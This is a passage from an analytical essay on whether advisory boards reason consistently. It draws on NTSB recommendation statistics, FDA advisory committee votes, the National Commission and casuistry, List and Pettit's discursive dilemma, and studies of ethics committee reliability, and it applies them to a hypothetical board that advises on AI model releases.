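The Board has, however, made its history look more consistent than it was. It said in 2021 that it had been calling for positive train control for more than fifty years, but in 1970 it asked only for a feasibility study of a much more limited system. Schanoes adds that satellite positioning wasn't readily available for civilian use until the 1990s, so positive train control could not have prevented many of the earlier accidents on the list. Hilgartner described committees that stage agreement among their members, and a board can also stage agreement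 with its own past. Outsiders could catch the exaggeration because the wording of the 1970 recommendation is still public.

### What the acceptance rate measures

The NTSB's best-known statistic is its acceptance rate. By the end of 2025, the NTSB had closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82 per cent of them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates vary so little that they are probably running totals, which one bad year would barely change.

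The counting method also affects the rate in other ways. If the Board sends one recommendation to ten airlines, the annual report counts it as one when issued but up to ten times when closed. An alternative remedy counts as acceptable if the Board thinks it meets the same aim. The rate excludes open recommendations, even those the recipient has refused. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies were open with an unacceptable response. Counting those as refusals would lower the rate by only about one percentage point.

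The Board's published figures for a single year don't always match. For 2025, the annual report lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, while the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 and nine, though both carry almost the same note on counting. Results also vary by recipient. InvestigateTV analysed recommendations to the FAA since 2000 for *Up in the Air* and found that the Board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. That figure includes replacements, so it isn't a rate of refusal.

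Even an accurate acceptance rate measures the Board's influence, not its consistency. It may also measure influence poorly, because the Board grades the replies itself and can raise its score by asking for less, as the feasibility study shows.

Better evidence of consistency comes from the recommendations and the letters about them. A researcher could pick pairs of accidents with the same hazard and check whether the Board asked for the same remedy, or pick similar replies from an airline and a regulator and compare the grades the Board gave them. The train-control letters pass a rough version of this test, but they cover only one campaign, which the Board is proud of, out of thousands of recommendations.

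### Committees that vote on drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some of its harder decisions about medicines. The committees hear the evidence in public, discuss it and usually vote, but the FDA can decide against their advice.

Researchers have repeatedly compared the votes with the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88 per cent of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote, according to a summary by Wonder (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA*. Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, reported that the agency usually followed votes in favour of approval but followed votes against it less often.

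Zhang, Schwartz and Ross had earlier found more disagreement, 22 per cent, for 2008 to 2015. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports 83 disagreements, which implies about 380 recommendations. In most of the 83, the agency was stricter than its advisers, and it was less likely to overrule a committee whose members agreed with one another. The two studies seem to differ on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers, perhaps partly because the agency sometimes rejects a drug after a favourable vote and approves it years later, so the result depends on when researchers stop counting.

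Approvals against a committee's advice attract the most anger but are rare. The FDA gave six between 2017 and 2022, according to the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. One was for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021.

These percentages also measure influence, not whether a committee would treat two similar drugs alike. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* notes that the agency says it cares more about the reasoning behind a vote than the totals. Researchers would need that reasoning to test for consistency, and they can study it because members discuss their views in public.

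They would find it harder than with the NTSB. Committee members who vote ten to three can have thirteen different sets of reasons, and the committee doesn't have to reconcile them. A review of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2021 also found that the FDA wasn't always clear or consistent in how it worded its questions to committees, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Two committees might therefore look inconsistent only because they answered differently worded questions about similar drugs.

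A committee also needs cases to review. The share of newly approved drugs that went before an advisory committee fell from more than half around 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from having panels vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that he left open the possibility of meetings on questions about a whole class of drugs. Days later he denied having said that the FDA would abandon the committees, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*.

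The meetings had already stopped by the time he spoke. The FDA convened no outside experts on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when a committee met to discuss two cancer drugs, according to *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). During this gap, the agency didn't always explain itself in public. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a private press conference at which a senior official anonymously criticised a treatment for Huntington's disease. Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim argued that the FDA can't lawfully stop convening the committees altogether, because the law requires meetings on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals", as quoted in RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate*.

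The meetings that followed gave mixed evidence of the advisers' independence. That summer, one committee voted nine to three against a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease and, a day later, ten to three for a melanoma treatment. The FDA's reviewers had called the main melanoma trial "not interpretable", according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*, so the members were plainly not trying to please the reviewers. The opposite votes don't show inconsistency unless the evidence for the two treatments was equally good.

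In July a different panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the panel did so despite a lack of substantive evidence that the drugs were safe or worked. The panel included people who promote such products, as *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had reported before the meeting. A panel like this may reason carefully and still reach a conclusion that other experts would not reach from the same evidence. Membership may soon change again, since the FDA announced a national search for new committee members in September (FDA, 2026).

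### Cases that have already happened

Accident investigators have an advantage over most other advisers because they study events that have already happened. They have wreckage and recordings to examine, and nobody disputes that the harm occurred. The same kinds of accident also recur. When a train passes a stop signal and hits another train, it is fairly clear which earlier accidents were similar, so the Board is less able to give inconsistent advice without anyone noticing.

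The invented board has to judge what people might do with a model that nobody outside the company has used. If the company waits thirty days and no attack follows, the members won't know whether the wait prevented one or wasted a month. So they can learn little from experience about whether their March advice was right, and therefore whether to repeat it. Drug committees are somewhere between the two, because they have results from patients who have taken the drug but must judge its effects on many more who haven't.

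Finished cases can also make consistency too easy. Once people know that a train crashed, the missing safeguard looks obvious, and they may blame decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. The NTSB mostly studies journeys that went wrong, not the many on which an extra device would have cost money and saved nobody, so it can recommend more protection every time without examining a case that tests that principle. Although the accident is over, the recommendation is still a prediction that a remedy will prevent the next one. The Board can be wrong about that, which is one reason it has a grade for recommendations it has reconsidered.

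An AI board would probably stay consistent more easily when investigating incidents than when reviewing models before release. Accident investigation therefore likely makes consistency look easier than it would be for release decisions. The US nuclear safety committee is a closer comparison for those decisions because it advises on reactors before they operate.

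## The case for deciding case by case without stated principles

Some people think advisers can properly judge each release on its facts without having a general theory. They reject an assumption shared by people who expect drift and people who trust published reasons, which is that an advisory board should have principles and keep to them.

### Reasoning from clear cases

*Casuistry* is a method of settling moral questions by comparing them with cases whose answers are already clear. The word now suggests clever excuses, but the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). As Tom Beauchamp explained in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), the casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, which has a settled answer, and asks which of its features the new case shares. Past cases also supply maxims, or rules of thumb,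 but the circumstances of a new case can override them.

Medical researchers, for example, clearly may take blood from a healthy adult who understands the purpose and agrees, and clearly may not take it by force. Suppose they ask a prisoner, who agrees because volunteers get better meals. He resembles the willing adult because he said yes, but if the ordinary meals are so bad that nobody would turn down the offer, he also resembles the person they forced. The casuist therefore asks about the food before deciding, and might give different answers for two prisons.

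Someone who started from the principle that research requires free consent would also have to ask about the food. Casuists conclude that the judgment comes mostly from comparing cases. They see a principle as a summary of past comparisons, useful for noticing what matters in the next case but without authority of its own. They also think firm principles can prevent agreement, since two people with opposed theories of consent may never settle that dispute and still agree about this prisoner.

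### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who reach one agree on the result in a particular case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they discuss something more specific. Sunstein was writing about law, but in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996), he suggested that such agreements matter in many other parts of social life.

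Three members of an AI safety board might agree that a company shouldn't release a model that imitates people's voices without their consent. One worries about fraud, another believes that people own their voices, and the third expects lawsuits. All three accept the narrow reason that the people imitated never consented. When they review a model that imitates faces, they can apply that reason again without settling whose theory is right.

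Members who share even a narrow reason have something to apply to the next case, which partly answers the worry about staged agreement on the diet committees Hilgartner studied. But Sunstein's theory gives little support to a board whose members agree only on the result.

### The National Commission, 1974 to 1978

Jonsen and Toulmin became interested in casuistry through working together on the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The U.S. Congress created the commission in July 1974 to advise the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. One of the scandals that led Congress to act was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated.

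The Secretary appointed eleven members. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, and the others came from fields such as law, ethics, theology and public affairs. The members chose their own chairman, the physician Kenneth Ryan. They served for the life of the Commission, which protected it from the gradual turnover that can shift a board's advice. The Commission was temporary, so it wasn't quite a standing board, but it lasted four years and produced 17 volumes by Beauchamp's count.

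Congress told the Commission to identify the "basic ethical principles" of research on people. It also listed specific subjects for the members to study, including research on children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. The most urgent was research on living fetuses, which they had four months to study. Jonsen, a commissioner, told the US health department in 2004 that the deadline left no time to wonder about their task, and "we simply went to work". Their first recommendations therefore came before they had agreed on any general principles.

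Toulmin, who worked on the Commission's staff, told HHS that the members agreed much more about which research was acceptable than about why. On a typical subject, perhaps two of the eleven dissented. The rest agreed, but Protestants gave Protestant reasons, Catholics gave Catholic ones and Jews gave Jewish ones.

The members also learned things from particular cases that they would have missed with only a general principle. Jonsen recalled that they had expected the authorities to be coercing prisoners into research, but found that much of the pressure came from other prisoners, who rewarded friends and punished enemies, and that research had become part of this. In another case, a lawyer told a public hearing that all research on young children was unacceptable. Toulmin remembered the commissioners saying afterwards that they must "find some way of decriminalizing Piaget", the psychologist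 who studied how children think. A principle that prohibited his work was obviously too broad.

But sometimes the members couldn't agree on a case either. Beauchamp, who had joined the staff as a young philosopher, later told a presidential ethics council that research on children had stalled the Commission for about a year. As Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, explained, the hardest question was whether researchers could expose children to more than minimal risk in a study that wouldn't directly benefit them. The Commission finally said yes, with two members dissenting, if the study met three conditions:

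- The risk is only slightly more than minimal.
- The procedures resemble ones the children have already experienced.
- The study is likely to produce important knowledge about their particular disorder.

This fits Sunstein's theory well, since members who disagreed about using children for the good of others settled on something more specific. But the dissenters were objecting to the principle they saw behind the conditions. One of them, the lawyer Robert Turtle, wrote that the policy would create a "doubly disadvantaged class of children", who were already ill and would now face additional risk because of their illness. Beauchamp agreed that the majority had relied heavily on the benefit to society. Making a question more specific doesn't always remove the disagreement about theory, which can still determine how people vote.

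### How the Belmont principles came afterwards

About halfway through the Commission's life, its members held a four-day retreat to discuss principles. They began with as many as seven and reduced them to three. After the retreat, the Commission hired Tom Beauchamp to write the document. In an HHS interview, *Tom Beauchamp*, he recalled asking the staff director what the three principles meant. The director said he wasn't sure and didn't know whether the Commission was.

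After almost two years of drafting, the Commission published *The Belmont Report* (1978), which sets out three principles and attaches a practical duty to each. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent, beneficence requires them to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, and justice requires them to choose its subjects fairly.

The Commission had finished its report on children well before this one, and Beauchamp said he always had the earlier dispute in mind while writing. He also kept checking his drafts against the Commission's other reports for contradictions. Casuists think principles should develop in much this way, as summaries that people test against cases they have already decided.

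The history is an imperfect example of casuistry, though. Congress had asked for principles from the start, and the Commission ordered papers on them from philosophers and theologians, which it printed in *The Belmont Report, Appendix Volume I* (1978). The members also chose their three principles with several subjects still to finish, so the principles could have influenced the later recommendations. Jonsen and Toulmin had a method to defend, and they were recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier. Even the location of the final edit is uncertain, since Jonsen remembered it happening at his home in San Francisco and Beauchamp in a government meeting room. But the early recommendations on fetuses show that the members could agree on specific advice before they had a theory.

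### From recommendations to regulations

Although the Commission could only advise, Congress made it difficult for the Secretary to ignore. He had 60 days to publish each recommendation and invite public comment, then another 180 days to decide whether to act on it. He had to publish his reasons if he refused, or carry out the recommendation as quickly as feasible if he accepted it. Congress later set the same deadlines, under *42 USC 300v1*, for federal agencies that received advice from another ethics commission.

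The Commission made more than 100 recommendations. According to Beauchamp, many became part of the main federal regulations on research with human subjects. Jonsen said that most did and "several did not", but he didn't name the exceptions. The Belmont Report, which was more philosophical, had a less direct effect. Robert Levine, who wrote its section on the difference between research and treatment, told HHS that none of the report itself is in the regulations. The regulations do contain some of its vocabulary, such as "generalizable knowledge", according to Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*. HHS's archived page, *Belmont Report*, describes the document as an essential reference for the committees that review individual studies.

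All of this measures the Commission's influence. Its written reasons are better evidence of its coherence. Jonsen said that each report had long chapters explaining how the members had reached their recommendations, so Beauchamp could check his drafts against those explanations. Congress had also planned a permanent advisory council and barred the Commission's members from joining it. To follow the Commission's reasoning, that council would have had to rely mainly on those chapters.

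### Three releases judged by analogy

Suppose the invented board had never published its principle on biological weapons, or any other. It reviews three AI models by comparing each with an earlier case, and publishes the comparisons.

| What the model can do | Closest earlier case | Difference that mattered | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write working attacks on common software | A security researcher who finds a flaw and gives the manufacturer time to repair it before publishing | None, although the model finds many more flaws | Give software makers access 90 days before anyone else |
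| Find the same flaws, but not write attacks | The model that writes attacks | Attackers would still need skill and time | Give software makers access 45 days early |
| Copy a voice from ten seconds of speech | The model that writes attacks, because banks that identify customers by voice need time to change their checks | Families can't install a repair against a fake call from a relative | Warn banks 90 days early, then allow copies only with the speaker's consent |

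The members might have different theories about all three, but a reader can still work out what they consider important. They want to give people time to repair a weakness, and they allow less time when the weakness is harder for attackers to use. Suppose a fourth model can write attacks only on old software whose makers have gone out of business. The published reason for a 90-day wait doesn't apply, because nobody is left to make the repairs. The users of this software are more like the families, so a reader would expect the board to recommend a lasting restriction instead of a delay.

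Suppose instead that the same members give the same advice on the first three models but don't record the comparisons. Outsiders can't tell from the recommendations why the board asked for 90 days for both the voice model and the one that writes attacks. Two members leave before the fourth model arrives. The others remember asking for 90 days when a model could write attacks, so they ask for 90 days again, and nobody repairs anything while the company waits. The advice on the first three models was as good as before, but the remaining members don't know which part of it to repeat.

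Judging case by case differs from making ad hoc decisions if the board records its reasons. A written comparison with earlier cases creates a narrow principle, because it commits the board to treating later cases with the same features the same way unless it can identify a relevant difference. A board that keeps such records can pass all three tests of coherence, even though it never collects its principles in a single document. Without records, even the board's members would eventually be unable to check whether they were treating like cases alike.

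### Can a company predict the advice?

A company may spend a year building a model before the board sees it, and would like to know in advance what the board will recommend. The original hypothetical board makes its recommendations easy to predict by publishing a threshold of a fifth of the laboratory steps. A board that reasons by analogy can't offer such an exact standard.

Critics can object that companies can't predict what a board will do if it decides case by case. Defenders can reply that most stated principles don't make a board's decisions predictable either. A company can't learn much from a promise to oppose "unacceptable" risk, whereas lawyers regularly use earlier judgments to predict what a court will do. But this reply works better for courts, which have many judgments to compare, than for a new AI board. A board that reviews two models a year will have only six cases after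 three years, and the next model may not resemble any of them.

### Technologies without clear precedents

A more serious objection is that reasoning from earlier cases may fail when a technology is new. Jonsen and Toulmin's history suggests otherwise. Casuistry, or case-based moral reasoning, flourished in the sixteenth century, when exploration and trade raised questions that older moral rules didn't fit. Theologians had long read a papal ruling of 1237 as forbidding maritime insurance, but by the sixteenth century merchants financing voyages to the Americas needed it. Advisers can also borrow cases from a related field, as the invented board did with security researchers, or build up new ones gradually, as an American committee did by reviewing gene therapy trials one at a time.

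Borrowed cases can mislead, however. A researcher usually reports one flaw at a time, while the AI model might find thousands at once, far more than software makers could repair in 90 days. If the board overlooks this difference the first time, it will repeat the mistake whenever it cites that case, and its advice will still look consistent. Beauchamp warns that casuists have no clear way to stop a series of cases from developing badly after a poor first analogy. The board could reduce this danger by recording what would make it abandon the comparison, such as evidence that most of the flaws were still unrepaired after 90 days.

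Sometimes advisers can't find a useful comparison. Jonsen said that the National Commission had no general answer to whether an emergency like polio could justify risky research on children. It decided that people would have to wait for such a situation and judge the details then. An AI board could do the same, but if a company wanted to release a model before a rival did, the board might have only days to think.

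### Principles that nobody states

Critics also argue that casuists rely on principles without admitting it. In Beauchamp's example, one person can't survive without another's bone marrow. No number of facts can tell us whether the second person ought to donate. We also need a value judgement, such as the belief that people should donate marrow to save others' lives. If advisers say the answer is obvious from the facts, they leave that belief unstated, so nobody can challenge it. Beauchamp blames the decline of casuistry after 1650 on a similar problem, that casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions.

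Jonsen accepted that maxims guide judgement, and thought the casuist's work was to decide which of several conflicting maxims should prevail. Beauchamp replied that this was reasoning from principles under another name. For an advisory board, the name matters less than whether critics can see the value judgement. The invented board's note on the voice model shows that the board cares about the speaker's consent, so a critic can ask why that consent is enough when the person who answers the phone may still be deceived.

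### Principles too general to settle a case

Stated principles may not decide a case. Levine said that principles as abstract as those in the Belmont Report "don't direct any particular action". The Commission didn't rank its three principles, and Toulmin thought its members hadn't considered carefully enough how to balance them. In the dispute over research on children, each side could appeal to at least one of the three.

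Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, observes that people who disagree deeply can agree on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", as well as on particular practices. The Commission's members likewise agreed on which research to allow without agreeing on why, and chose three principles before they were sure what the principles meant. A board that publishes a list of principles may therefore hide as much disagreement as one that publishes only decisions.

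Beauchamp answers that people should make abstract principles more specific. A doctor who studies her own patients has a duty to them and also to future patients who could benefit from the research. Her hospital might adopt a rule clear enough to apply, either forbidding doctors from doing research on their own patients or allowing it if they fully disclose both roles and any conflict between them. In their 1970s textbook proposal, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, he and James Childress similarly planned to use principles to help resolve cases and to use the cases to test the principles.

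A board needs some experience before it can state a principle this specific. Before anyone had tested a model, the invented board could hardly have known that a fifth of the laboratory steps was a sensible threshold, so it would probably have had to judge its first few releases without a threshold.

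## Whether binding power makes boards more consistent

A board can contradict itself just by counting its votes, whatever powers it has. This is one reason to doubt that boards that can forbid something contradict themselves less often than boards that can only advise against it. People who expect advisory boards to drift predict that difference, because they blame the drift on a lack of authority.

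### A dangerous model that the board would release

Suppose a three-member board will hold back a release only if the model is above the danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. The members vote on each condition and on the release.

| | The model is above the danger threshold | The safeguards are inadequate | Hold the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
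| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members have applied the rule correctly. Yet the board has decided by two votes to one each time that the model is too dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that the company may release it. B and C both favour release, but B trusts the safeguards and C doesn't think the model needs them.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. In one example, three judges must find a defendant liable if he had a valid contract and breached it. Two judges find that there was a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both, so a majority would find him not liable. Courts make binding decisions, so the problem isn't unique to advisers.

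The votes can take place at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI board could find in March that a certain kind of model is dangerous, find in June that a certain safeguard is inadequate, and in September clear a model of that kind that relies on that safeguard. Its September advice would conflict with its published findings even if no member had changed their mind.

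### List and Pettit's theorem

A board might hope to avoid the dilemma by counting votes differently. List and Pettit proved that no method will always work if it meets three conditions:

- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It counts all members equally, so the result doesn't change if two members swap views.
- It treats all questions alike. The board's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, and the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer.

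For some combinations of views, any such method will leave a question unanswered, produce a contradiction, or fail to accept something that follows from the board's other answers. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

The three-member board shows why. Exactly two members believe that the model is dangerous, two that the safeguards are inadequate, and two that the board shouldn't hold the release. Since the method must treat every two-to-one vote the same way, regardless of who the two members are or what the question is about, the board must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the board's own rule. Rejecting them also breaks it, because the board would then hold the release while concluding that the model is safe and the safeguards are adequate.

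None of the conditions concerns what happens after the vote. The proof is the same whether the company must obey the board or can ignore its report, so giving the board a veto wouldn't remove the problem.

The theorem shows that contradictions are possible, but not that they are common. List and Pettit show that majority voting stays consistent on a board with an odd number of members if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. Suppose a relaxed member thinks the model is safe and the safeguards are adequate, a cautious one disagrees on both points, and a third thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate. The third member is in the middle of the line, so the majority agrees with them on every question and is as consistent as they are. Boards are probably more likely to contradict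 themselves when their members worry about different things, as B and C do, than when some members are more cautious than others.

### What the remedies cost

The third condition is the easiest to give up. List and Pettit call it demanding, and a board can drop it by voting only on the premises, here the danger and the safeguards, and then applying its rule to those results to decide on release. Under this *premise-based voting*, the three-member board would hold back the model. Its advice would always follow from its findings, but it would sometimes recommend what most of its members oppose.

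The board could even recommend something that all its members oppose. Suppose the rule has a third condition, that a delay would give testers time to find something useful, and each of the three members rejects a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board recommends delaying a release that all three members would allow. List and Pettit make the same point with an example of workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for safety equipment.

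Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If B knows the premises decide the outcome, B can vote that the model is safe despite believing it is dangerous. The danger condition then fails and the company can release the model. The board's record now contains a finding that most members don't believe, and the board may cite it as a precedent.

Another remedy is to vote on the questions in a fixed order and accept whatever the earlier answers imply about the later ones. If the three-member board votes on danger and safeguards first, it must hold the model back. If it votes on the release first and danger second, it approves the release and then finds the model dangerous. Its rule allows such a release only if the safeguards are adequate, so it has to record that they are, although two members think they aren't.

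A board that changed the order between March and September could therefore give opposite advice on two identical models, even if no member changed their mind. Writing the order into the remit would prevent this, but if the host writes the remit, it can choose the order more likely to end in a release. Members may also disagree about which questions are the premises. Someone who is sure a model is fit for release might treat that as evidence that its safeguards are good enough.

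A board can also require more than a simple majority. If it faces three linked questions and adopts only positions that more than two-thirds of its members support (five votes on a board of seven), it can't contradict itself. But it will often have no position, and List and Pettit warn that most groups couldn't get anything done this way.

An advisory board may find it easier than a board with a veto to leave the question of release undecided. It can publish its findings on danger and safeguards, report that its members were divided on the release, and leave the decision to the company. A board with a veto must either use it or let the release go ahead. On this point the theory slightly favours advisory boards, although a company that wants to release its model will probably be glad if its advisers can't decide.

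Finally, the board can let one member decide everything, or only resolve contradictions. List and Pettit call this the "authority strategy", meaning authority over the other members, not over the company. If one member decides everything, the board is as consistent as that member, but the company could have hired a single adviser instead.

### Committees that can stop animal experiments

Most American institutions that experiment on animals must send each research plan, or *protocol*, to a committee that can refuse it. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether these committees agree with one another. They recruited a random sample of 50 committees, and each supplied the last three animal-behaviour protocols it had reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols then went to another committee in the sample for a second review. The committees could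 approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer it for more information, or reject it, according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* (*Animal Welfare*, 2001).

The first and second decisions were statistically unrelated. The committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, even on the more severe procedures.

The committees could still have agreed on most protocols. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98 per cent of their own protocols. If the second committees had approved, say, 80 per cent, the pairs would have agreed on whether to approve about 79 per cent of the time by chance alone. More worryingly, the first committee's decision didn't help predict the second's. However, because nearly all the first decisions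 were approvals, there were too few refusals to detect a pattern easily.

The second committees tended to be harsher, but Plous and Herzog thought this explained only part of the result. These committees were judging strangers' work, and their decisions had no effect on the research because the home committee had already ruled. The study therefore compared binding decisions with non-binding opinions. A committee may be harsher when it doesn't know the researchers, or when a refusal affects no one.

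Hansen and colleagues, who include staff of the campaign group PETA, attribute the high approval rate to the committees' closeness to the researchers. At 21 leading institutions, animal researchers made up an average of 67 per cent of the committee. Hansen and colleagues argue that members avoid criticising colleagues who may later judge their own protocols. If they are right, the power to refuse didn't protect the committees from the pressure to please their host institution, which supposedly makes advisory boards drift. But a high approval rate could also mean that researchers know what their committee wants and submit acceptable plans.

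Detailed criteria might help boards be more consistent. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that the reviewers in Plous and Herzog's study disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except expected pain, the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes a 1989 study in which 32 committees reviewed the same four hypothetical protocols. They generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether the research was justified. The committees had the same power over both questions, so their authority can't explain why they agreed more on one.

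### One study, many ethics committees

Researchers who want to study patients in England's National Health Service generally need a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. The Health Research Authority, which oversees 67 of these committees, sometimes sends the same application to many of them to see whether they agree. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises and a test in which doctors submitted their own trial to 12 committees without telling them it was a test.

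| Proposed study | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| A box meant to make it safer for parents to sleep beside a newborn | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Withholding feeds from premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

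The last column gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the group reached the same opinion. A provisional opinion lists what the researchers must change or explain before the committee will decide. In the first two exercises the committees couldn't question the researchers, and some of the unfavourable opinions might have changed if they could have. The transfusion figures are for final opinions, which most of the committees gave after exchanging letters with the doctors.

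These exercises come close to testing the effect of authority directly. The committees that reviewed the herbal medicine and sleeping box studies knew that real decisions had already been made, so their opinions would change nothing. The committees that reviewed the transfusion trial thought they were deciding whether it could go ahead. If responsibility for the outcome makes committees more consistent, they should have agreed more about the transfusion trial than about the other two studies.

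Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its points that most of the other committees also raised. The average was 0.32 for the transfusion trial, 0.35 for the sleeping box and 0.23 for the herbal medicine. Committees that believed their decision counted were therefore no more consistent than those that knew their opinion of the sleeping box would not count. This is weak evidence because the proposals were different, and only the transfusion doctors could answer questions. Herbal medicine was also unusually contentious, which probably explains its low score.

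The score is also crude. Twelve of the 20 committees that reviewed the sleeping box commented on matters such as typing errors and layout in the information for participants, and these comments counted towards their consistency. If only one committee had noticed a serious danger, its score would have fallen.

Even so, the committees' reasons varied widely. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine study, but only eight of those points came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe also found no clear reason why committees with similar recorded discussions reached different opinions. They report that earlier studies had found committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but often not in their reasons, much as B and C both favour release for different reasons. A researcher who knows only a committee's opinion can't predict how it will treat the next proposal.

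American committees on human research have the same problem, although they work under common federal regulations and can all consult the Belmont Report. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) describes a study of the quality of cancer care that needed approval at 65 institutions. Boards at Harvard, the research organisation RAND and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the plan. Twenty of the 65 local boards still demanded changes to it, and 35 demanded changes to the consent form. Six wouldn't let the researchers contact a patient until the patient's doctor had actively agreed. Rice argues that such boards obstruct research, but these figures come from the cancer researchers.

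Other researchers have found much the same. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) covers 61 papers on variation between ethics committees, almost a third of those it analysed. Several of the 61 report that committees applied the same guidelines differently. Committees that review animal research have been studied less. Varga searched for empirical studies of how well they work and found only 19 papers that qualified.

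### Would the same board do better with a veto?

These studies are strong evidence that the power to refuse isn't enough to make different boards agree, but much weaker evidence about whether one board would agree with its own earlier decisions. The three committees that rejected the transfusion trial all objected to its plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out, and two of them thought this was wrong in any randomised trial. A committee that always refuses such trials is coherent, and disagrees with the other nine because it has a different principle. But this test could not distinguish it from a committee that rejected this trial after approving another opt-out trial the month before.

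It is also possible that authority helps a little, since none of the studies compared these committees with similar ones that could only advise. Binding power may help indirectly by giving people a reason to complain. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (2024), an Irish case report, cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months getting approval from several committees. Researchers who face such delays have reason to compare what different committees ask for. Trace and Kolstoe say that researchers are quick to complain about inconsistency, and the Health Research Authority has introduced standard forms, training and the shared reviews to reduce it. A company that can ignore its advisers has less reason to check whether they have contradicted themselves. English committees are inconsistent despite this scrutiny, but they might be more so without it.

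There is little evidence on how a committee with binding power changes over time. *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* (2013) reports interviews with researchers about trials that randomly assign whole groups, such as one hospital's patients, to a treatment. Some said reviews had become smoother as committees got used to these trials, while others said the process had become more cumbersome. Both groups could be right about their own committees, and neither was comparing two reviews of the same proposal.

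An experiment could test the effect of binding power more directly. Researchers could ask 40 panels of similar experts to judge the same dozen grant applications over a year. A funder would promise to follow the decisions of half the panels and treat the others' as advice. Two of the later applications would repeat earlier ones with only the names and other irrelevant details changed. A third would repeat an earlier one but change a feature that the panels had said was important. If binding power makes boards more coherent, the panels that have it should more often repeat their decisions on the two applications with irrelevant changes and explain any change in their decision on the third. The grants would have to be real, because people who only pretend to have power may not feel responsible for their decisions.

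Without such an experiment, the best substitute is to study a single committee whose powers changed. For example, an American committee that reviewed gene therapy trials lost its power to approve them but continued to give advice. Its members and cases also changed over the years, so a fair comparison would need similar trials from before and after it lost that power.

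## Nuclear, gene-technology and biosecurity committees over time

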